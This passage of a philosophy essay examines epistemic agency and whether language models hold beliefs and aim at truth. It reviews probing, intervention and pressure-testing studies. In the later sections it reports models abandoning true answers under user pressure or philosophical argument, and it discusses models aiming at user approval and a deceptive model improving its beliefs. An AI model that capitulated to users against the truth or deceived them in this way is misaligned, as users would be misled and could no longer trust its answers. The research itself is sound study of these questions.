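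Having conceded this, he can no longer claim that believing is itself an exercise of agency. On his account, Campbell's beliefs are like the tan in Simion's example, a product of agency but not an exercise of it. Campbell exercised epistemic agency months ago when he trained his palate, but he exercises none when he tastes a whisky and believes that it is twelve years old.

Responsibility for a belief then has to come from something the believer did earlier or could do now. Olson's example is Jones, who believes a university is conspiring to make his daughter fail. Jones has seen its library, tutors and other student support, and he knows from his own time at college how hard the first year can be. Olson says Jones should believe otherwise, and could if he reflected more impartially. This is plausible if Jones has some reason to suspect he is being partial. If he has none, it is harder to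 say what he should have done differently.

The concession also makes epistemic agency depend heavily on motive. A second drinker who did everything Campbell did purely for pleasure, and developed the same palate, would not have exercised it. Campbell's own motive is partly social, but Olson accepts that practical interests can give rise to epistemic ones and requires only that the goal be predominantly epistemic. It may be impossible to tell from behavior alone whether an AI system meets this condition when its goals are in doubt.

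What Olson keeps still matters. Simion points out that epistemic norms apply to judging, wondering and inquiring as well as to believing, and that the first three involve as much agency as any ordinary action. Campbell can taste a whisky carefully or carelessly, and tasting it carelessly is a fault in his inquiry. He therefore controls something that epistemic norms govern, even if he does not control his belief.

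Kristoffer Ahlstrom had defended a similar view in a dissertation that Kornblith supervised, *On Epistemic Agency* (Ahlstrom, 2010). Ahlstrom says that people exercise epistemic agency whenever they act in an effort to reach their epistemic goals, and he thinks there is only one such goal, true belief. He argues that a concept of agency has a purpose if it separates useful advice from useless advice, even if the agency involved is ordinary. For example, telling a medical student who is learning to read x-rays where to look on the plate, and how, helps her, but telling her which beliefs to form does not, because she cannot form them on request. She can follow her teacher's instructions without reflecting on her own beliefs, and that is enough for this kind of agency.

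### Biases that people do not notice

Olson treats Ahlstrom, who later published as Ahlstrom-Vij, as a more direct challenger than Kornblith. According to Olson, Ahlstrom-Vij argued in a 2013 paper that if we have epistemic agency, we should be able to improve where we fail systematically. Cognitive biases are such failures, he argued, and we cannot correct them ourselves. He concluded that we cannot rely on ourselves for epistemic improvement. Olson reads this as an argument that we lack epistemic agency.

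One obstacle is that people do not notice their own biases. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Procedural Justice and the Problem of Intellectual Deference* cites a study by David Armor in which about 85% of participants rated themselves as more objective than the average member of their group. If "average" means the middle of the group, at most half can be above it, so at least about 35% of participants were mistaken. If it means the mean, they could all be right, provided a few extremely biased members pulled it down. In studies by Emily Pronin and colleagues, people rated themselves as less susceptible to each of several biases than the average American or their own peers, which Pronin calls the bias blind spot.

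Pronin and Matthew Kugler attribute the blind spot to how people check themselves for bias. People look inward, find no sign of bias, and conclude that they are unbiased. But the processes that cause bias are mostly inaccessible to introspection, so people would find no sign of it even if they were biased. Telling them to reflect more critically therefore does little to help, because those who need the advice will tend to think it does not apply to them, and those who follow it will still be relying on introspection.

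Pronin and Kugler also found that participants who first read a paper about the limits of introspection were less inclined to claim that they were less biased than their peers. This gives Olson some support, since a person can choose to read such a paper, just as Campbell chose to read tasting notes. But in the study the researchers supplied the paper, and admitting that one is biased is only a first step. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that losing a reason not to listen to advice does not give people a reason to listen.

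People also tend to reject methods that would make them more accurate. Ahlstrom reports that in many fields, simple statistical models can make people's judgments considerably more reliable. The standard example of when to overrule such a model comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. If a model is good at predicting whether a man will go to the movies in a given week, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you would be right to ignore the model. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they actually have, so they overrule the model when they should follow it.

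Overconfidence seems to be a major reason people depart from reliable statistical models. In a study of professional financial analysts, greater confidence was associated with more departures from a highly reliable model for forecasting earnings. Other researchers found that neither rewards for accuracy nor simple motivational statements reduced overconfidence. Rigorous feedback reduced it somewhat. In an experiment by Sieck and Arkes, people who received such feedback relied more on a statistical model than a control group did, and their judgments improved as a result.

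These findings count against the assumption that people who aim at the truth will get closer to it. The analysts were presumably trying to forecast accurately, and this led them to overrule the model. Aiming at the truth may even do harm. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, takes the evidence to suggest that a commitment to forming beliefs reliably leads people to second-guess rules of thumb that already work well.

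Ahlstrom-Vij's remedy in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) is to interfere with other people's inquiries, which he argues is sometimes justifiable. In the dissertation, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it restricts how people may inquire, without their consent, and aims to make them epistemically better off. American judges already do something like this when they keep evidence about a defendant's character from a jury.

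None of this implies that people lack epistemic agency as Ahlstrom defined it in 2010, which requires only that they act in an effort to reach an epistemic goal. The dissertation calls Kornblith's skepticism premature. It concludes that people would often form more accurate beliefs if they had less freedom to exercise their agency, which assumes that they have some. The evidence is a much better argument for restricting epistemic agency than for denying that it exists.

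### Correcting by the right amount

Someone who discovers a bias still has to correct for it properly. As Olson presents it, she must correct whenever she is biased and only then, and always by the right amount. Ahlstrom-Vij allows that a person might manage this but thinks it unlikely.

Olson first questions why failure in one area should matter so much. He imagines a pianist who plays Chopin's nocturnes well but cannot keep time in fast pieces such as Mozart's *Rondo alla Turca*, even though she has learned all the notes. Nobody would deny that she is an agent when she plays the piano. Similarly, if people cannot correct some biases, their epistemic agency is limited, as all agency is.

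He also thinks the standard for correction is too high. Suppose an archer misses the target by three feet to the left, adjusts her aim, and then misses by two feet to the right. She has overcorrected, but her second shot is a foot closer. This is easy to generalize. If the original error is e and the correction is c in the right direction, the remaining error is

|e − c|

which is smaller than e whenever c is greater than 0 and less than 2e. The archer's error was three feet and her correction was five. Any correction of less than six feet would have improved her shot, so precision matters much less than Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement suggests.

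The same formula also shows what is right about his requirement. If e is zero, every correction makes things worse, so it matters a great deal whether people can tell when they are biased. Two more of Olson's characters illustrate the danger. Black sees one black cow in Germany and concludes that all German cows are black. Green, an agricultural expert, has seen that nearly all German cows are splotched (Olson stipulates this for the example), but she is too skeptical to believe it. Black would benefit from more caution, but Green is already too cautious. Sophie, having learned not to trust what she overhears, could end up like Green.

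The archer can also see where her arrow landed, an advantage that people with biases usually lack. Jones has no similar way to see how far his belief about the university is from the truth. Olson's successful learners did get similar feedback, since Campbell could compare his impressions with the tasting notes and Sophie had Carrie. Feedback is also what worked in the experiments on overconfidence. Olson's examples therefore make a good case that people can improve how they form beliefs when they can find out how accurate they were, but a weaker case when they can't.

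Olson also considers the objection that the archer may just have been lucky. If all she knows about archery is to draw, aim and let go, her second shot may have been closer by accident. He replies that someone can try to reach a goal without knowing how, or even whether she can. In an example he borrows from Donald Davidson, someone tries to make ten carbon copies by pressing hard with a pen, while doubting that it is working. If the copies come out, that person has made them intentionally.

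This is a good reply if the question is whether the archer is an agent, because a shot that owes something to luck can still be something she did. It does not show that her aim has improved. One better shot is little evidence of that, and we would have to watch her shoot many more arrows to find out.

### Whether reflection adds accuracy or autonomy

Ernest Sosa gives reflection a more important role than Olson does. *The Value of Reflection* (Grimm 2014) sets out Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, as when good eyesight leads her to believe correctly that the neighbor's dog is in the yard. Her knowledge is reflective if the belief is also guided by her well-founded belief that her eyesight is reliable in these conditions. Sosa compares animal knowledge to finding gold in the dark, which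 is worth doing, though it is better to find the gold in daylight and know what one has found.

This kind of reflection does not necessarily make a belief more likely to be true. Grimm points out that a person's eyesight does not improve when a laboratory tells her it is excellent.

Sosa's most common argument for reflective knowledge appeals to coherence. If someone who believes that the dog is in the yard asks herself whether she knows it, any answer other than "yes", even "who knows?", conflicts with her belief. Grimm objects that this applies only to people who ask the question. Someone who declines to reflect has no opinion about her belief that could conflict with it.

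Sosa also thinks that a rational person should want to be able to answer doubts about her beliefs. Grimm agrees that doubts often need an answer, but he finds that people usually answer them without thinking about their own faculties. If you believe that your bank is open on Saturday, and a friend tells you that local banks have been cutting their Saturday hours, you can answer the doubt by calling the bank. If doubt did require people to establish that their perception is reliable, it would presumably also require them to establish the reliability of whatever convinced them of that. Sosa replies that people who are convinced that their perception is reliable cannot coherently wonder whether it is. Grimm objects that, by the same reasoning, being convinced that the bank is open should already have been enough to rule out doubt about it.

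That leaves Sosa's suggestion that reflection makes a belief the person's own doing. Grimm tests it by imagining a supermarket whose automatic doors all connect to a central monitoring system, which lets reliable doors keep running, shuts down unreliable ones and calls for repairs. A door that merely reacts to shoppers does not become autonomous because another device reacts to it. Grimm admits that the example is imperfect, since doors have no beliefs. Still, it shows that monitoring can plausibly improve a system's reliability without giving it any autonomy.

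Grimm thinks autonomy comes from endorsing one's ends. People may be unable to make their beliefs aim at anything other than truth, but they can regard truth as worth pursuing, approve of how they pursue it, and try to improve their methods. This would make their beliefs more fully their own without necessarily making them more accurate, so Grimm considers it more an ethical gain than an epistemic one. He sees that his proposal invites Kornblith's regress, since the endorsement might be just another automatic response. He does not solve this problem, but says he knows of no more promising way to defend Sosa's high regard for reflection.

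In *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, Mason argues that reflection helps only if a person's beliefs respond to it. She relies on Richard Moran's distinction between two stances people can take toward their beliefs. In the theoretical stance, someone knows what she believes in much the way she knows her height. In the deliberative stance, she treats the belief as something she is committed to and may have to revise. If someone could not change any of her beliefs, noticing contradictions among them would not make them more coherent. Defending a belief also takes more than knowing what supports it. For example, a student may argue brilliantly for an ethical position her professor assigned even though she disagrees with it.

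Mason's point gives Kornblith's opponents something better to appeal to than reflection alone, because it concerns what happens to a belief after someone assesses it. It also shows how Olson's account differs from Sosa's. Sosa is mainly interested in the standing of a particular belief, and in his later work he ranks highest the beliefs guided by a person's awareness of her own competence. Olson is interested in what a person does about the beliefs she has yet to form. Grimm's proposal is closer to Olson's, since both make caring about the truth and trying to pursue it better central.

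### Three questions for any system

In these examples, people sometimes aim at the truth without getting closer to it, and sometimes get closer without having tried. Some of their improvements last and others affect a single belief. It therefore helps to ask about aim, reach and accuracy separately. The following questions are a distillation of the dispute, and neither Olson nor his critics list them in this form:

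1. Does the system start the change itself, with the aim of believing more accurately?
2. Does the change reach one answer, one context or a lasting disposition?
3. Does accuracy improve?

The question about aim comes from Olson's definition. The answer can still be yes when there is outside help, since Carrie's correction prompted Sophie to change but Sophie decided what to do about it. The participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiment are a less clear case, because the researchers chose both the training and its purpose. The supermarket's monitoring system starts repairs without anyone's help, but the aim of having reliable doors belongs to the store. The method matters less than who chooses it. If a pill made people less hasty, someone who took it for that reason would exercise epistemic agency in Olson's sense, but someone who swallowed it unknowingly would not, even though it would change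 them both in the same way.

For Olson, epistemic agency requires an effort to change a disposition. A juror who rereads one witness's testimony before voting may change a single belief. If she resolves to give every witness a fair hearing throughout the trial, she changes more than one belief, but perhaps not how she judges people afterward. These cases blend into one another in people, but the boundaries between them are sharper in a language model. When Claude Sonnet recalculated the counter, the recalculation could affect that answer and the rest of that conversation, but it did not change the model's weights.

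The question about accuracy comes mostly from Ahlstrom-Vij, and answering it requires counting losses as well as gains. If a system reconsiders a set of answers, each of which is either right or wrong, then

change in right answers = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

A system that corrects many mistakes may still end up less accurate if it also abandons many correct answers. For Olson, such a system could still be an epistemic agent, since trying is enough, but it would not be a good one. Accuracy can also improve without any agency on the believer's part. A judge who keeps misleading evidence about a defendant's character from the jurors may make their verdict more accurate, but the jurors did nothing to bring that about.

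## Whether language models have beliefs and epistemic aims of their own

A system can aim to make its beliefs more accurate only if it has beliefs and aims. We usually infer people's beliefs from what they say and do, but a language model's statements are weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing would probably produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" whether or not it believed anything. Researchers have therefore looked for better evidence in how models behave across many situations or in what happens inside them.

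### What theories of belief imply for models

On dispositional theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes it is raining if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were raining. Robert Stalnaker gave a matching definition of desire, on which to want something is to be inclined to act in ways that would get it if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if its behavior makes sense as that of a rational believer. None of these theories requires any particular structure inside the system.

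Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires on these theories. Their argument concerns language agents, programs that store observations, goals and plans as text and feed them back to a language model to choose the next action. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. All those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning that the agent wanted to hold a party.

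Representational theories require more, because they take a belief to be something inside the believer that has a meaning and plays the right part in causing behavior. Jerry Fodor added that the commonsense generalizations about belief and desire must be largely true of such states. Language agents pass this test easily, because their memories are English sentences, stored in a file, that affect what they do next.

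They pass so easily because engineers built them to store sentences this way. A language model without such a file has only its weights and activations, which nobody can read as sentences. Other theories are also harder to satisfy. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an unconscious system with all the other dispositions would be a borderline case. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role that psychology finds it plays in human minds, and models may be too different internally for anything in them to play that role.

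For a model on its own, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate issues. The second is harder to study than it sounds. Economists can find out how confident a person is by paying her for her forecasts. If she announces probability x for some event, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

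p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = p, so she does best by reporting what she really thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model. It can't receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for beliefs inside.

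### Four conditions for a belief-like state

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes some of a model's activations and predicts whether the sentence the model has just processed is true or false. This is a bit like using a brain scan to infer whether someone believes a claim. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany truth. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

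- **Accuracy.** The state should mark sentences correctly where the model ought to know the answer, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It need not be right about free will or Keynesian economics.
- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together. A model that strongly believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also strongly believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should mark truth in different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
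- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as a belief.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

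Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an odd or an even number of stars, but a coherent believer's probabilities for the two should add up to one. But many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as truth. Uniformity would help to rule these out, but there is some evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that models seemed to encode truth differently for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

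More recent results are better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Changing activations along the direction a probe had identified reliably changed the models' behavior, and training on diverse data yielded a direction for truth that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, and making models bigger may not be enough to improve it. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, although models trained this way also made more logical errors.

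The four conditions describe a model at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should replace her probabilities P₀ with P₁(·) = P₀(· | E), so her new confidence in any claim equals her old confidence in it given E.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had earlier tested small language models for something close to this. They trained the models on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which worked like "less than" and "greater than". If a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. The training texts were consistent, but the models' degrees of belief were still inconsistent overall. The researchers then had the models write texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained them further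 on those texts. The models gradually became more coherent. When they received new evidence, they also adjusted their other beliefs roughly as the Bayesian rule requires, as long as this self-training continued.

Betz and Richardson concluded that their models could count as epistemic agents, by which they meant systems that hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally. Olson requires much more than this. The researchers, not the models, decided that each model would train on its own texts. The names also referred to nothing outside the experiment, so a model could become more coherent without learning anything about the world.

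### Belief Dominance and the HOT-3 indicator

The most direct attempt to connect beliefs in models with self-monitoring comes from research on consciousness. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems, taken from neuroscientific theories. One of them, HOT-3, has two parts. The system must be an agent guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and it must have a strong disposition to update its beliefs in line with its monitoring of its own thinking. (HOT stands for "higher-order theories", which explain consciousness by a mind's representations of its own states.)

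*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this indicator by creating conflicts between what a model had learned in training and what it read in a prompt. A typical prompt stated that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. The researchers treated the internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs, and the final answer as an action.

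To measure the strength of each belief, they copied an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a second run of the same model. The second run began with the words "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activation replaced the one for "x". If the model went on to mention Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They tried each activation at several layers of the second run, and one mention was enough. Belief Dominance (BD) is the average score over the whole reasoning text:

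BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here g is the text, |g| is its length in tokens, L is the number of layers, hᵢₗ is the activation at token i and layer l, and ψ is the score of 1 or 0 for belief b. In practice, the researchers used only a range of later layers and skipped tokens at which neither belief appeared. Subtracting one belief's dominance from the other's shows which is ahead:

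BDDiff = BD(Paris) − BD(New York)

The researchers ran the test on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly without interference. The table gives the median differences for Gemma and Llama over 300 questions, with the France question as the example, and Qwen's results were similar. Positive numbers mean the model favored the true answer.

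| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
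| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave the false claim more weight when it came from an encyclopedia than when it came from Reddit, as one would expect of something that responds to evidence. Llama favored the true answer throughout, while Gemma leaned toward New York even when the source was an anonymous Reddit post. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a second task, in which the models had to say what a pronoun such as "it" referred to. The difference was typically positive when a model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one.

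The researchers tested whether the representations caused the answers. While the model was reasoning, they repeatedly added an activation that encoded the belief it had not acted on. They counted a success whenever this moved the model's relative preference between the two answers in the intended direction, which would happen about half the time by chance. On the factual questions, Gemma's success rate was 85.4% when they strengthened the false answer and 66.7% when they strengthened the true one. Llama's rates were 75.5% and 83.3%. A success did not require the final answer to change, although the researchers report that the intervention could change it too. Adding noise or unrelated representations had no similar effect.

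These results support the first part of HOT-3 if a belief is, as the researchers define it, a representation that emerges in response to an input and guides the output, whether or not the model holds it to be true. The table shows that telling the models to treat the user as authoritative moved both of them further toward New York than citing an encyclopedia did, even though the instruction provides no evidence about France. A person who received that instruction might answer "New York" without believing it. Belief Dominance therefore seems to track acceptance at least as much as belief.

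For the second part of HOT-3, the researchers tested whether models could report the strength of their own beliefs. They divided the dominance scores into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labeled questions and asked it to label 810 others, telling it that the labels measured its "brain activation". Guessing would have given 33% correct labels. Gemma labeled 48% correctly for the true answer and 42% for the false one, while Llama labeled 46% and 54% correctly.

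Each model was better at predicting its own scores than the other model's in cases where the two differed, which suggests that it wasn't relying only on which prompts tend to get which labels. In Gemma, inserting a representation of the false answer without changing the text also raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47%, so something in the model's internal state was affecting its reports.

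The last test measured conflict, which was high when both beliefs were strong and about equally so. When instructed to favor the user, Llama adopted the false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When instructed to favor its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% and 7% of cases, respectively. Llama may have detected the conflict and therefore followed its instructions more closely. The researchers say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require further work. HOT-3 also requires a strong disposition to update beliefs in response to monitoring, and following an instruction about whom to trust is at best a limited example of that.

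### What a model represents and what it does

Even if a model has the right representations, it may not act on them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze drawn in text characters. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze at every step but had no record of its earlier moves. The researchers analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

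They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From the moves it chose, they inferred how much it valued each possible situation. Combining the two gives the belief-action gap:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over the four moves it could have made, T(s, a) is the situation that results from making move a in situation s, and g is the value the model seems to place on that resulting situation. E averages over the situations the model might be in, weighted by its estimated beliefs. R is zero when the model makes the best move given its own beliefs and values.

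Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But in situations outside the probes' training data, the rate at which they identified the model's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after.

These figures depend on the inferred values, which were not very good at predicting the model's moves. They predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the difference between the two sets of estimates.

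Other results do not depend on the inferred values. In three illustrative cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model favored as it reasoned. Its preference changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with any of its reports about the current situation switching between right and wrong, so changes in what it reported about the maze rarely explain its changes of preference.

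The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the maze from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it mostly favored the move that went with the reasoning. Editing the model's activations worked much less well. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. This conflicts less with Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' success rates than it may seem, because they counted any shift toward the intended answer, while Okcu and colleagues counted only a switch to the intended move.

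Theories of belief differ on whether the model that walks into the wall believes that the way is blocked. On Marcus's definition, it does not, at least at the moment of moving, because it is not disposed to act as if the way were blocked. A representationalist can say that it has the belief and fails to use it. People do this too, as when someone drops an eggshell where the kitchen trash can used to be, even though she knows she moved it. But if such lapses were common, a model could improve its beliefs a great deal without acting any better.

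### Core beliefs

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others because so much else depends on them. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would affect all counting and measuring, while learning that a friend has moved house changes little. Ludwig Wittgenstein called such firmly held beliefs "hinges" because inquiry depends on them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) expect a person to keep a core belief even when she cannot answer an argument against it, and they test whether language models do the same.

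The researchers put five falsehoods to 16 models: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026. Once a model had rejected a falsehood, the researchers presented up to 20 challenges of four kinds. They questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticized its way of arguing. They offered no evidence for the falsehood itself. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment about the truth.

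All 16 models gave in at least once. The older ones typically gave in within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals but gave in to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that they could not verify their own reasoning without relying on it, and then treated this concession as a reason to doubt the particular fact.

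The test was a hard one to pass. The researchers ran each conversation five times, and one capitulation was enough for a model to fail. If a model had an independent 10% chance of giving in each time, it would fail with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Sokol and colleagues do not report how often models gave in, and they group suspending judgment with asserting that the Earth is flat. They also did not test people. A philosophy student may agree during a seminar that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, yet still act afterward as if she is awake. Some of the models' replies likewise look more like playing along than changing their minds. GPT-4o invited the user to "walk together on this shared ground" before describing how a flat Earth would look. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could be pretending without indicating it.

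According to Sokol and colleagues, the models held out as long as they had a rebuttal and gave in when they ran out. But an argument that a trained system can't verify anything applies equally to every claim, including the user's, so it gives a model no reason to move toward the user's side, even though giving in may look like the responsiveness to reasons that epistemic agency seems to require. A good reasoner would notice this, or at least suspect that an argument against 2 + 2 = 4 contains a mistake.

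### Pattern completion and commitment

Skeptics can explain many of these failures by saying that the models never believed anything. The simplest version of this view is that models only predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 of a language model without any additions that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that later training rewards models for more than predicting text.

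A better skeptical argument is that a model does well on questions that resemble its training data but fails when they differ in ways that matter little to someone who understands the subject. Millière and Buckner accept that there is evidence for this, since superficial changes to a task's wording can make a model's performance collapse. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can use that belief however the question comes up. If a model can use it only in familiar phrasings, it may be more accurate to say that the model has learned to complete certain kinds of text than that it holds the belief.

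This argument challenges coherence and uniformity, and Mendozza and Søgaard's evidence was weakest on coherence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of coherence in settings such as medical screening and the bluffing game Werewolf. If a model acts as if it had a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to predict its various answers reasonably well; otherwise, saying that the model has the belief explains little.

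But the argument does not show that models have no beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may fail at a task for reasons other than lacking the ability in question, just as it may succeed by using a shortcut. They also note that models have been shown to write things that appear nowhere in their training data. If models fail only on unfamiliar subjects, the natural conclusion is that their beliefs are patchy. People's beliefs can be patchy too, as when a student can state a law of physics but not apply it outside the exam.

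Other skeptics may grant that models have informative internal states but deny that these states can be right or wrong. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a frog whose neurons fire when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the neurons represent whatever makes them fire, they represent "fly or bee" and are never mistaken. The usual solution is that the neurons represent flies because evolution selected them for detecting flies.

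Training might do the same for a language model, but training it to predict text rewards it for matching what people write, including falsehoods. A state that seems to mark sentences as true might therefore have the function of marking what people would say. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training can select for representing the world itself. If that is right, a model's internal states can be mistaken in the way a belief can.

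Even so, a broken fuel gauge is also wrong, and nobody thinks it believes the tank is full. The deepest skeptical objection is that a believer not only carries information that may be wrong but also commits herself to a view and treats evidence against it as something she must answer. If someone shows her that she has contradicted herself, she sees that she has to give something up. The models in the core beliefs study responded to contradictions by giving up arithmetic. The model that walked into a wall had contradicted its own report and did not detect the contradiction.

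If this objection is about belief, it rules out too much. A dog can believe that there is food in the bowl without seeing itself as committed to anything, and Melis and Blakey's young children revise their beliefs before they can think about evidence as such. It is a stronger objection to epistemic agency. A system might have beliefs in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, and those beliefs might respond to evidence, without the system ever treating an error in them as something to correct. The second part of HOT-3 comes closest to testing whether a system treats its errors this way, but it has less evidence behind it than the first part.

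### Whether a trained tendency toward truth is an aim

On Olson's account, an epistemic agent must also aim to believe more accurately. Developers train models to give correct answers, and many models now tend to do so. This tendency could be a model's own aim even though it came from developers, because the origin of an aim does not determine whose it is. People's interest in the truth is their own, even though much of it came from evolution and schooling.

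Something can have a tendency, and even a function, without having an aim, as a heart does when it pumps blood. Whether a tendency counts as an aim depends on the theory of desire. On Stalnaker's theory, a model aims at the truth as long as it is disposed to act in ways that would lead to the truth if its beliefs were correct, such as looking up a fact or redoing a calculation. On the hedonic theory, wanting something involves being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without feelings would have no desires.

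Chris Heathwood takes a position between these. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn had imagined a man with only the disposition, who is in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning from its basic goals, and not if it acts from habit. They propose this as part of a theory of wellbeing, but it also suits epistemic aims. By this test, a model might be aiming at the truth if it works out that it can't answer a question without tracing a program and then traces it, but it would not be if it answers "Paris" because that is what usually follows the question.

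A language model might also be aiming at approval. Herrmann and Levinstein write that training on people's ratings makes models "better at telling users what they want to hear". Users usually want correct answers, so in most conversations a model that aimed at approval would behave like one that aimed at truth, but the two would differ when a user is wrong and does not want to hear it. In Huang and Zhang's counter task, Claude Haiku's reversals look more like attempts to agree, while Claude Sonnet's recalculations look more like attempts to find the right answer. Neither is conclusive, since a model might also recalculate because people rate visible effort highly.

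Aiming to say what is true is different from aiming to believe what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that having more true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive people, just as it would help an honest one. A deceptive model may therefore have a strong reason to improve how it forms beliefs. An honest model may simply report whatever it already believes, so its honesty does not show that it wants its beliefs to be more accurate.

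Olson's requirement also extends beyond the question at hand. Sophie resolved to be less hasty in general, not just to get "ad hoc" right. When Sonnet traces the program again, it aims at most to get this counter right. To have the kind of aim Olson describes, it would have to treat a wrong answer as a sign of a fault in how it reaches answers, and try to correct that fault.

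## What a model can detect about its own beliefs and errors

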